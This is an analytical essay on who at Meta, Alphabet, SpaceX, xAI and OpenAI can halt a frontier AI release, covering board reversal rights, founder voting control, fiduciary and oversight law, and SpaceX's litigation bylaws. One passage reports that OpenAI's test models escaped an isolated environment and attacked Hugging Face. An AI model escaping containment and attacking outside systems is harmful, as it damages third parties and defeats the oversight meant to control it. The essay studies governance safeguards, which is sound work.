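On the institute's scale, a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or enough detail on governance, and a D means a weak one with poorly defined governance and accountability. The highest grade any company received for its safety framework was Anthropic's B−.

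These grades are weak evidence of who can stop a release. Meta names the officers who approve its models and Google does not. Google's framework still received the higher grade because the experts also judged matters such as threat analysis and security. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and each grade averages several opinions. The second column may reflect a company's treatment of whistleblowers more than the powers of its board.

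In written comments, the experts criticised Google for "a lack of clear decision-making authority". The institute added that it was unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executive leadership, and recommended that Google appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. The experts also objected that Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment decisions.

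The experts criticised xAI most harshly. In their view, it had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, so its thresholds were "effectively non-binding". They received the August 2025 version of xAI's framework as evidence, although xAI had added the risk owners' audits in December. The criticism about audits was therefore out of date when the experts received the evidence on 3 June, but it applied again by the time the institute published it in July, because xAI had dropped the audits from the 30 June version. The criticism about the missing decision-maker applies to all three versions.

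A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about Google in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The review gives the researcher's own view rather than GovAI's and does not use a scoring system. The researcher thought the new version was better overall, mainly because it tracks some risks earlier and raises the standard of security. But the researcher thought the governance section needed "more substance", since it left out who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

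The reviewer also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have separate documents on how they meet their legal obligations, while Google appears to have kept everything in one framework. The researcher tentatively welcomed this, and a single text is easier to follow. Having only one framework also makes Google less likely to have published the missing details in a companion document.

### Missing powers and undisclosed ones

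The experts' comment about Meta accurately describes the framework but not the directors' legal position, because a board's general power to overrule management does not depend on a safety framework. The frameworks do not include a procedure for bringing the decision to the directors, though a company may have one that it has not published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem in its own work, noting that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

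A framework's omission of the board proves little by itself, as Google's documents show. Google's Launch Review forum was already approving models in February 2026, but the April 2026 framework doesn't mention it. The three councils may also have continued their work after Google removed their names from the framework. Serious disputes quite possibly go to Alphabet's board under an internal rule. xAI's framework is even weaker evidence because it doesn't mention anyone who takes part in the decision, even people who are required to.

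Meta's omission of the board is more informative because the company names two officers, describes what each does and lists who receives complaints from staff. An account this detailed would probably mention the board if releases also needed its approval or if it heard about disputed releases beforehand. Meta's directors may still receive briefings on new models as part of their ordinary business, but the framework does not entitle them to any.

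Directors can ask management for its internal rules and, if there are none, pass a resolution requiring management to bring disputed releases to the board. Shareholders and the public have to rely on what the company publishes. An unpublished procedure may work well while management follows it, but a chief executive could abandon it without anyone outside noticing. xAI's audit duty was public, so anyone who compares the December and June versions can see that it is gone.

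## What a board reversal right is and when it binds

Since December 2023, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the board to overturn the chief executive's safety decisions. The frameworks of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no such rule, though each company could adopt it by copying one sentence. The rule's effect would depend on what directors need in order to use it, and on how much of that a founder with a majority of the votes can take away.

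### OpenAI's wording

In the original version, OpenAI (2023) makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the default decision-maker. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive can reject it or decide without the group. The board can then review the decision and, "where necessary", "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

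OpenAI does not define "necessary", so the directors decide when to step in. They have no duty to examine any particular decision, and a release does not have to wait for them to review it. If a chief executive held a model back, the directors could use the same right to order its release.

An approval right is stronger than a reversal right because it blocks a release until the directors agree. With only a reversal right, the release goes ahead unless the board acts. An approval right also makes it easier to stop a release in a close vote. If all twelve of Meta's directors voted, six could withhold approval, but it would take seven to reverse a decision.

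In 2023 OpenAI accompanied the board's reversal right with rules for keeping directors informed. The Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, had to send the board a monthly report. When the advisory group's chair passed a case to the chief executive, the board received it too. Directors were to have the documents they needed "without needing to proactively ask", and they could call for an outside audit of the test results.

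In September 2024 OpenAI gave much of this work to its directors' Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a member until then. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can, "along with the full board", delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. It cannot use this power to speed up a release. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could impose a delay by itself.

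The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same reversal sentence, but its rules on decision-making no longer include the monthly report or the automatic supply of documents. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. The change mainly affects directors who have not heard about a dispute, since they would not know what to ask for. They may learn of it from the committee's briefings, if management is frank in them.

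OpenAI accepted firmer terms when it restructured in October 2025, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. It is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know which actions need approval.

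OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote for regulators and uses as its framework under California's Senate Bill 53, contains no reversal right. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases. Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the committee "for oversight", which need not mean approval. It is therefore uncertain whether the company would also be breaking state law if its chief executive ignored a reversal by the board.

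The 2025 wording was still current in September 2026, but Constantin (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI had begun to revise it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### The committee's record

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, and waiting for the answer also delayed the model. Kolter also testified that there had been no pushback.

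This first-hand testimony under oath shows that the committee is active in practice. However, it comes from the committee's own chair, and the quoted passages do not include the names of the models or the length of the delays. Kolter also described the committee's actions as requests. If management agreed to wait each time, whether the committee could impose a delay over management's refusal is untested. No public evidence shows OpenAI's directors reversing a safety decision that the chief executive wanted to keep.

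OpenAI held back models twice more in the following months. In August it slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development at that level until adequate safeguards exist. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September the company decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced both as its own decisions, so neither counts as a use of the committee's power. The August case does show that a framework can stop a model without anyone being overruled, if it makes a halt the default.

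No founder has a majority of the votes at OpenAI, so Kolter's committee could make its requests without wondering whether Altman would vote its members out. Its record is therefore a guide to what a reversal right can do in fairly good conditions.

### The replacement argument

Suppose Meta copied OpenAI's sentence on the board's reversal right, and Zuckerberg approved a model release that most of the directors thought too dangerous. According to the argument that voting control makes the right ineffective, the directors would not reverse him because they would foresee that he could replace them. If they reversed him anyway, he would replace them and the new directors would restore his decision, so the model would be released either way.

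The claim about foresight assumes that directors care more about their seats than about the outcome, and some surely do not. A board seat is a part-time post, and the thought of losing it will hardly sway a director who expects a release to kill people. But the founder's votes also make a reversal look futile. A director who would give up a seat to stop a dangerous model might not give it up to delay the release by three weeks. The founder's choice of directors may matter more than their fear of removal or sense of futility, because a founder who picks people with the same views on AI risk seldom has to threaten them. Even these directors can change their minds if the test results are bad enough.

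Whether the founder would replace the directors depends on how much their decision harms him. A ten-day halt to a minor model is not worth a public fight with his own board, but an indefinite halt to the company's most important model may well be. Replacing directors would also reveal to staff, regulators and investors that the board had thought the model dangerous, and the founder, as a large shareholder, would bear part of any fall in the share price. A private threat would do him less harm, but it works only if the directors believe it. This step of the argument is therefore convincing for long halts of valuable models and rather weak for short ones.

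New directors would probably restore the decision to release, since the founder would have chosen them for that purpose. But they would know that a majority of the previous board had judged the release too dangerous, and some candidates would refuse a seat for that reason. The facts could also have changed by the time they voted. If engineers had used the delay to fix the fault, the new board could approve the release without overruling the old board, because the fix would have met its objection.

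The argument also assumes that the controlling shareholder wants the model released. That is the natural case to worry about at Meta and SpaceX, where the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, but a controlling shareholder might not want the release.

### Five conditions

A reversal binds if it prevents the model's release for as long as the directors intended. The directors must act in time, have the information they need, be willing to reverse the decision, and keep their seats, and the company must obey them.

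Timing means the matter reaches the board before the decision takes effect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but by then people may have begun to use it. Decisions during testing are even easier for a board to miss, because they have no launch date. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether the committee knew about any of the earlier warning signs.

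A case can also fail to reach its reviewers because someone misstates the rules. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. The safety board was made up of staff, not company directors, but a board of directors that relies on management to refer cases could miss one in the same way.

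Information means that the directors see the evidence without management filtering it. OpenAI's committee members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, indicated at the trial that it had no staff for AI safety research. The committee therefore depends heavily on the company's own experts. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded one group of these experts, the Preparedness team, in July, which OpenAI denies. Under the 2023 rules, that team's monthly reports went to the board.

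Willingness means enough directors vote to reverse. They have to accept the commercial loss and have enough confidence in their own judgement to contradict people who usually know the technology better. Tenure means they keep their seats until the reversal has had its effect. That takes only two weeks for a two-week delay, but for a permanent halt they or like-minded successors would have to stay indefinitely.

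Obedience means that staff carry out the board's order, which matters because directors do not run the servers or hold the passwords. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had been instrumental in the dismissal, later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman won that dispute without a majority of the votes. A founder who has a majority could also lead a staff revolt, and employees who expect him to prevail have less reason to side with the directors in the meantime.

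### A worked example

If each condition has a probability, given that the earlier ones hold, then the probability that a reversal binds is their product:

*P* = *p*(timing) × *p*(information) × *p*(willingness) × *p*(tenure) × *p*(obedience).

The table below covers a model that well-informed, independent-minded directors would want to hold back for three months. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate the odds at any real company. Both columns assume the company has a reversal right.

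| Condition | No controller | Controller who wants the release |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Information | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Willingness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tenure | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Obedience | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.035 |

A controller reduces the chance that the reversal binds from about one in three to about one in 29 by changing only directors' willingness to reverse a decision and their tenure. Even without a controller, the right fails more often than it works, although each condition is at least as likely as not to hold. The chance that the reversal binds is the product of the conditions' probabilities, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Directors with perfectly secure seats therefore provide no check if nobody tells them about the model.

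A written reversal right, together with a duty to refer cases to the board, mostly improves timing. Suppose the two raise the probability that a matter reaches the directors in time from 0.4 to 0.8. This doubles the product in both columns, from 16% to 33% without a controller and from 1.7% to 3.5% with one. In this example, they still help under founder control, but the gain in percentage points is about a tenth as large as it is without a controller.

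The result depends heavily on how long a delay the directors want. If they ask the controller for two weeks rather than three months, he can hardly replace them in time and has less reason to try. With willingness at 0.4 and tenure back at 0.95, the product is about 22%. A board under founder control is therefore much more likely to get a short delay for a specific test than an open-ended halt.

The formula leaves out two opposing effects. Managers who expect the board to examine a release may fix its problems beforehand, in which case the right would be useful even if the board never used it. But a controlling founder could weaken the conditions that the table holds constant, because managers who know the founder will win have little reason to bring a dispute to the board or to give it the most worrying evidence.

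### What remains under founder control

A board that cannot make its decision last can still delay a release, leave a written record and resign in public.

The 20-day notice period at Meta and SpaceX is long enough to repeat a disputed test, restrict the first release to a small group of users or warn a government agency. It is too short to develop a new method of making a model safe, though Alphabet's directors could have much longer. Kolter's testimony suggests that directors could gain time more quietly by asking for more data before the final review. A founder would find it awkward to dismiss them for wanting to read test results. But this works only if the release has to wait for the data, and OpenAI's reversal sentence does not require that.

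A resolution with reasons, or a dissent in the minutes, records what the directors knew and when. The founder can replace the directors who wrote it but cannot honestly claim later that nobody warned the company. Such documents can come out years later. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a memo to OpenAI's board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and in May 2026 he confirmed under oath that he had written it, according to Fortune. Such a record can help a court or regulator assign blame after an accident. It helps prevent one only if the prospect of blame makes the founder more careful.

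Directors can also leave, and American securities rules make some departures public. Companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K. Item 5.02 of that form applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about it. A dispute over whether to release a dangerous model would qualify. The company has four business days to file a report that briefly describes the disagreement. It must also file any letter the director has written to it about the circumstances of the departure. If the director replies to the company's account, the company must publish the reply within two business days of receiving it.

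If a founder removes a director without cause, the company has to report the removal and its date, but this item does not oblige it to explain the disagreement. A director who expects to be removed therefore has a reason to resign first and put the objection in a letter.

Resignation has drawbacks as a safety measure. It removes a vote against the release and saves the founder from having to remove the director. The company writes the first description of the dispute and need not publish any test results, while the director must still keep the company's secrets. Many directors would rather leave quietly, and one who gives only personal reasons may never trigger the fuller disclosure. Threatening to resign may be more useful than resigning, because the founder can still avoid the publicity by agreeing to another test.

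The disclosure rule in Item 5.02 covers Meta and Alphabet, and it has covered SpaceX since it went public in June 2026. It did not bind xAI, a private company with no duty to file these reports, so a director could have left over a Grok release without the public learning of the departure or the reason for it. OpenAI is still in that position, although Not For Private Gain cites reports that it plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI's directors do, however, have a written reversal right, which directors at the other three companies lack.

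### Four disputes

The replacement argument fits best when the controller is also the chief executive and wants the release. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX could be in this position, and each also runs the staff who would have to carry out a reversal. The directors would do best to ask for something feasible in the time they have, such as a particular test or a smaller first release.

Alphabet could see the opposite dispute, in which Pichai wants to release a Gemini model and Page and Brin want to stop it. Founder control would then make a reversal more likely to bind, because directors who side with the founders would not risk their seats, while directors who side with Pichai would know that the founders can replace them. The threat of replacement that might silence Meta's board would push Alphabet's board towards caution. If willingness rises to 0.9 and tenure to 0.99 in the worked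 example, the product is 51%, compared with 26% without the written right. Page and Brin do not run the company day to day, so the main danger is that they hear about the release too late. A duty to bring disputed releases to the board would therefore help them more than it would help anyone at Meta.

If Page and Brin disagree, neither controls the board. If one founder wanted to remove the directors for reversing a release and the other opposed him, the first would need about half of everyone else's votes. Shareholders who did not vote would in effect support the directors, because removal takes a majority of all votes, not just those cast. The directors' seats would be nearly as safe as at a company without a controller, and the reversal right would bind about as strongly. But a split between the founders could also divide the board. Alphabet has ten directors, and a five-to-five vote would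 leave Pichai's decision to release the model in place, whereas under an approval right the same tie would block the release.

The controller may also be more cautious than the board. If Zuckerberg decided that a model was too dangerous and his directors wanted the revenue, he could decline to release it. Directors with OpenAI's reversal right could order the release over his objection, but he could then use his votes to replace them and restore the halt. Page and Brin would find it harder to stop a release, because neither is chief executive. If the board and Pichai both favoured a release, the model could be in use for months before a shareholders' meeting.

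Meta could let its directors use the right only to make a decision more cautious, as OpenAI's committee can by delaying a model. This would avoid giving them a new way to force a release, but they could still order one by ordinary resolution under the board's general authority to overrule management. Protecting the directors from removal would carry a larger risk. It would strengthen them against a reckless founder, but in this dispute it would keep in office the directors who wanted to release the model.

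## What the law requires of directors and controlling shareholders

A founder with voting control can replace directors but has no authority over their decisions while they are in office. The directors of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have a legal duty to use their own judgement about releasing a model, and a director who approves a release only because the founder wants it breaches that duty. But the duty exists to protect shareholders rather than the public, and courts seldom overrule directors who informed themselves and acted honestly.

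### What directors, officers and controllers owe

SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) put directors in charge of the business, as the Delaware Code does by default at Meta and Alphabet. This authority carries fiduciary duties, which require directors to act with care and loyalty toward the company and all its shareholders, including those with one vote per share. A founder can ask directors to approve a model, or threaten to remove them, but they are not obliged to obey.

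Zuckerberg is a director, an officer and the controlling shareholder of Meta, and each role carries different duties. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) explains the differences. The decision came in a shareholder's suit against Meta's leaders in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Officers are agents of the company and owe it a duty of obedience, which may require them to carry out board decisions they would not have made themselves. If Meta's board voted to hold back a model, Zuckerberg would probably have to comply as chief executive, whatever he did next as a shareholder.

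Shareholders who use their votes have a much lighter duty, even if they control the company. They must not harm the company or its minority shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. The Court of Chancery set out this rule in January 2024 in a case about Sears Hometown, a retailer whose independent directors planned to liquidate part of the business. Edward Lampert, the controlling shareholder, thought the plan would destroy value, so he acted by written consent to remove two directors and change the bylaws to make the liquidation harder. The court held that he had acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds, though it awarded damages to minority shareholders over the buyout that followed.

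Lampert acted much as a founder would against a board that blocked an AI model. The case suggests that a court would examine the founder's reasons but would accept an honest, reasonable belief that the directors' decision was bad for the company. A founder who had never read the safety staff's evidence would have a harder time meeting that standard. Even then, the court would consider harm to the company and its other shareholders, not to the public.

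Page and Brin may not owe even this duty. Under the Delaware Code, a controlling shareholder has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power that gives it the equivalent of majority control. Neither founder has a third of Alphabet's votes. They count together as a "control group" only if an agreement, arrangement or understanding between them gives them joint control. Both still owe directors' duties for what they do on the board.

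At SpaceX, only the chair, the chief executive or a majority of the directors can call a special board meeting. Musk is both chair and chief executive, so without him, five of the eight directors would have to call a special meeting about a Grok release. A director who attends and disagrees with a decision must put the dissent in the minutes or file it in writing, because the bylaws otherwise presume assent.

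### The duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight is meant to ensure that directors hear about serious risks. It goes back to the 1996 *Caremark* case, which involved a health-care company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. The Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about the company's compliance with the law.

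Shareholders normally enforce this duty through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Because the board usually decides whether the company sues, shareholders must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially.

They must then show one of the two failures described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019). Either the directors "utterly failed" to adopt a system for reporting critical risks to the board, or they had one and did not monitor it. In practice, the second kind of claim depends on warnings, or "red flags", that the directors knew about and ignored. Both kinds require that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly neglecting their job, rather than just carelessly, and that their failure harmed the company. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces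 Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a common description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a suit can get past the first stage. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, made many customers ill, killed three and led the company to recall all its products (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). The board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report contamination, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The directors argued that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety.

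The importance of food safety to Blue Bell was part of the evidence of bad faith. Directors of a large company can honestly overlook a minor risk, but it is hard to believe that an ice cream maker's directors were trying to do their job if they never asked whether the ice cream was safe. According to a law firm's memo, *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), a board that leaves compliance entirely to management may have failed in its duty.

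Lockwood (2019), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, points out that the court was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient for the suit to continue, and did not find the directors liable. Gibson Dunn (2019), another law firm, thought the facts were too extreme to apply to most mature companies.

### Would a catastrophic AI risk qualify?

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether directors must oversee the risk that an AI model contributes to a catastrophe. *Marchand* supports the view that they must. A biological weapon made with a model's help could kill far more people than the contaminated ice cream in that case did. Meta, Google and xAI have each published a framework about severe risks, so their directors can hardly claim that such risks are unforeseeable.

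The duty also applies to large companies with many products. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let an oversight suit against Boeing's directors proceed after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing was closely regulated, but its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case later settled for $237.5 million.

A court could instead treat an AI release as an ordinary commercial risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because judging such risks is part of directors' job. AI is also less central to these companies than ice cream was to Blue Bell. Meta earned nearly all of its 2021 revenue from advertising, and SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses. This argument weakens as the companies build more of their products around AI models.

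California's law is the best answer to the *Citigroup* objection. Large developers must now comply with their own published frameworks, so a board that doesn't ask whether management carried out the tests neglects a legal obligation as well as a business risk. But a modest reporting system may satisfy the board's oversight duty. Meta could point to its two responsible officers and its board's oversight of regulatory compliance, although *Marchand* suggests that the officers' work helps the directors only if they hear about it.

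The claim would therefore be strongest against directors who had received no reports on dangerous capabilities, and weakest against directors who had read the reports and approved the release anyway. The duty gives directors at Meta and Alphabet a personal reason to demand the regular reports that the frameworks do not require. It does not oblige them to respond to a report in any particular way, as long as they act lawfully and in good faith.

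Oversight law could also affect directors who take over after a founder has removed their predecessors. A resolution in which the old board explained why it was holding back a model would be a red flag for the new directors. But they would face a suit only after the model had caused the company a loss, because a near miss would give shareholders no damages to claim.

### Harm outside the company

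Directors' duties also depend on whose losses they must consider. James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta's leaders, argued that most investors own shares in many companies and lose money when Meta profits by harming the wider economy. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded Class A shares in June 2023, and many had a legal duty to diversify. McRitchie pointed to reports that Instagram worsened teenagers' mental health and that traffickers used Meta's platforms. He also noted that Meta's board had highlighted $5 billion of safety spending, while the company spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

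Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. Directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company and must try to increase its long-term value. They may consider harm to other people, but only as far as it affects the company.

Shareholders' interests can differ greatly from society's when a model is dangerous. Suppose a release would add *G* to the value of a company worth *V*, but with probability *p* would destroy the company and do harm *H* to everyone else. Shareholders gain on average if *G* is greater than *pV*, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Society as a whole gains on average only if *G* is greater than *p*(*V* + *H*).

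Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would gain $20 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of wiping out the company's value and causing $10 trillion of harm to other people. The shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so the release leaves them $10 billion better off on average. Other people's expected loss is $100 billion, so society as a whole is $90 billion worse off on average. If the release were legal, directors who approved it would be acting consistently with their duty to shareholders.

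They could also lawfully refuse. Laster wrote that a company which becomes a "pariah" by causing serious harm cannot create durable value for its shareholders, and that directors should take this into account. Under the business judgement rule, courts generally defer to informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. A board that held back a model for fear of ruining the company would almost certainly defeat a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue. Delaware law therefore allows directors to be cautious, but does not require them to be cautious for the public's sake.

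The requirement to obey the law is a firmer limit on directors, who breach their duty of loyalty if they choose to break it because the profit exceeds the fine. Laster quoted an earlier ruling that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", and concluded that regulation controls harm to outsiders better than directors' duties do.

A company could also bind its directors through its charter. Laster drafted a sample clause that would confine a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, and a similar clause could address dangerous AI models. Meta would need Zuckerberg's votes to adopt one, and at any company the clause would not settle who decides whether a model is too dangerous.

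### New limits in Delaware and Texas

Laster also warned that Delaware could not demand much more of companies, because those that objected could incorporate in another state. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which became law on 25 March 2025, was widely seen as an effort to win back companies that were considering leaving after recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

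SB 21 mainly concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that approval by either an independent committee or a majority of the disinterested shareholders' votes can now protect most of these deals from challenge, whereas the courts had required both. This change would matter if Meta bought an AI start-up from Zuckerberg, but seldom for a model release, from which all shareholders profit in proportion to their shares.

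Controlling shareholders no longer have to pay damages for a breach of duty unless they were disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or obtained an improper personal benefit. Under the *Sears Hometown* rule, a controlling founder who was grossly negligent towards the company in removing directors would still be in breach. A court might block the removal, but it could no longer order the founder to pay damages for gross negligence alone.

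SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge directors as too close to the founder. If a listed company's board finds that a director is independent under the exchange's rules, including in relation to the controlling shareholder, courts presume that the director is disinterested in deals to which the director is not a party. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption.

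Shareholders challenged SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026. The court held that the new protections do not unconstitutionally take away the Court of Chancery's powers and that the legislature could apply them to earlier transactions.

Texas went further with *S.B. No. 29* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* states the aim of making Texas "the corporate law capital of America". The law wrote the business judgement rule into statute for listed companies and others that opt in. Shareholders of these companies can hold directors and officers liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's powers or knowing violations of law. According to The Texas Lawbook, the law also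 requires more detailed allegations, narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records and lets companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing derivative suits.

These rules would make a suit like *Marchand* harder to bring against SpaceX's directors. A shareholder would have to argue that the directors committed intentional misconduct by failing to ask about Grok's dangers, and would have fewer documents to prove it.

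### What SpaceX's bylaws add

SpaceX adopted the full 3% threshold for derivative suits. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, valued such a stake at about $37 billion, based on an earlier company valuation of $1.25 trillion. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the share sale valued the company at $1.77 trillion, which puts the stake at about $53 billion. Valor, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, appears to qualify because its 6.7% of the Class A shares is nearly 4% of all shares. Valor may therefore be one of the few investors able to sue SpaceX's directors, including Gracias, on the company's behalf.

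The bylaws that SpaceX adopted on 15 June 2026 also require shareholders to take their disputes first to the Texas Business Court, where they have no right to a jury. Arbitration applies only if a court finally rules that the Business Court cannot hear a particular claim. Some press summaries describe the bylaws differently. Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*, relaying a Reuters report, stated that they would "funnel any disputes into mandatory private arbitration".

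Manesh expects claims under the Securities Exchange Act, which covers most securities fraud, to go to arbitration because only federal courts can hear them. A derivative suit over the board's oversight of Grok would ordinarily stay with the Texas judges, but if SpaceX misled investors about Grok's safety, their fraud claim would probably go to arbitration.

SpaceX's bylaws provide for a court to review an arbitration award for legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact, much as an appeal court would. SpaceX is relying on a Texas statute that allows this, but the US Supreme Court has held that parties cannot expand judicial review by contract under the Federal Arbitration Act. Manesh considers it an open question which statute would apply. If the federal act does, a critic's complaint, reported by Fortune, that arbitration would also eliminate appeals could turn out to be right in practice.

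SpaceX's provisions ban class actions, in which one shareholder sues on behalf of many, in every forum. It is unclear whether courts will enforce that ban outside arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor found very little case law on such bans, and the few courts that had considered one disagreed. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) cites law professor Ann Lipton's view that the provisions together may dramatically reduce shareholders' practical ability to sue collectively. Meta and Alphabet would have trouble copying the arbitration clause, because Delaware prohibits its companies from requiring arbitration of disputes over their internal affairs.

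SpaceX shareholders need, in effect, $1 million of shares to submit a proposal, far less than they need to bring a derivative suit. That is still a lot for small investors, who can qualify under the ordinary federal rule with as little as $2,000 of shares held for three years. SpaceX's bylaws apply the $1 million threshold even to proposals that shareholders submit under the federal rule. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold and propose a safety committee for Grok, but it could not force the directors to create one.

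### Two settlements

Two derivative suits against the leaders of Meta and Alphabet show what shareholders can obtain where the rules are less restrictive. In the Meta case, shareholders sought more than $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers for allegedly letting Facebook violate a 2012 privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The alleged violations led to a $5 billion penalty and a new order in 2019.

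The trial began in the Court of Chancery on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. They later disclosed a payment of $190 million, which is large for an oversight case but less than two days of Meta's 2021 profit. Because the case settled, the court did not rule on whether the directors had failed in their duty, and it set no precedent on how closely Meta's board must monitor a dangerous product.

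The Alphabet settlement did more to change how the board works. Pension funds had sued the company's leaders in federal court in California, claiming that the leaders had neglected compliance and so exposed Google to antitrust penalties. In the settlement, announced in 2025, Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance system. It also agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance, separate from the audit committee that had previously done this work, and a committee of senior executives reporting to Pichai. Alphabet must keep the reforms in place for at least four years.

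Alphabet set up its board's Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 under a settlement that arose from antitrust issues, not AI safety. The settlement's announced terms cover oversight of regulatory risk and compliance and give the committee no veto over products. Still, California's law makes compliance with Google's safety framework a natural subject for the committee. Its members could ask whether the required safety case existed before a Gemini release and take the matter to the full board if it did not.

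The settlement also makes the committee more durable than one the board creates by choice. Page and Brin could vote out its members, but Alphabet could not abolish the committee during the agreed period without breaching the settlement.

### The legal force of a published framework

If a large developer does not follow its published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under Senate Bill 53. At its 2021 rate of profit, Meta would earn that much in about 13 minutes. The finding that the company broke the law may matter more than the penalty, especially since directors cannot treat a fine as an ordinary cost of doing business.

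The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of the law. At least once a quarter, developers must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This gives Meta's directors a source of information that the Chief AI Officer does not control, whereas Meta's own framework does not promise that complaints will reach the board. However, a quarterly report can arrive too late for directors to stop a release.

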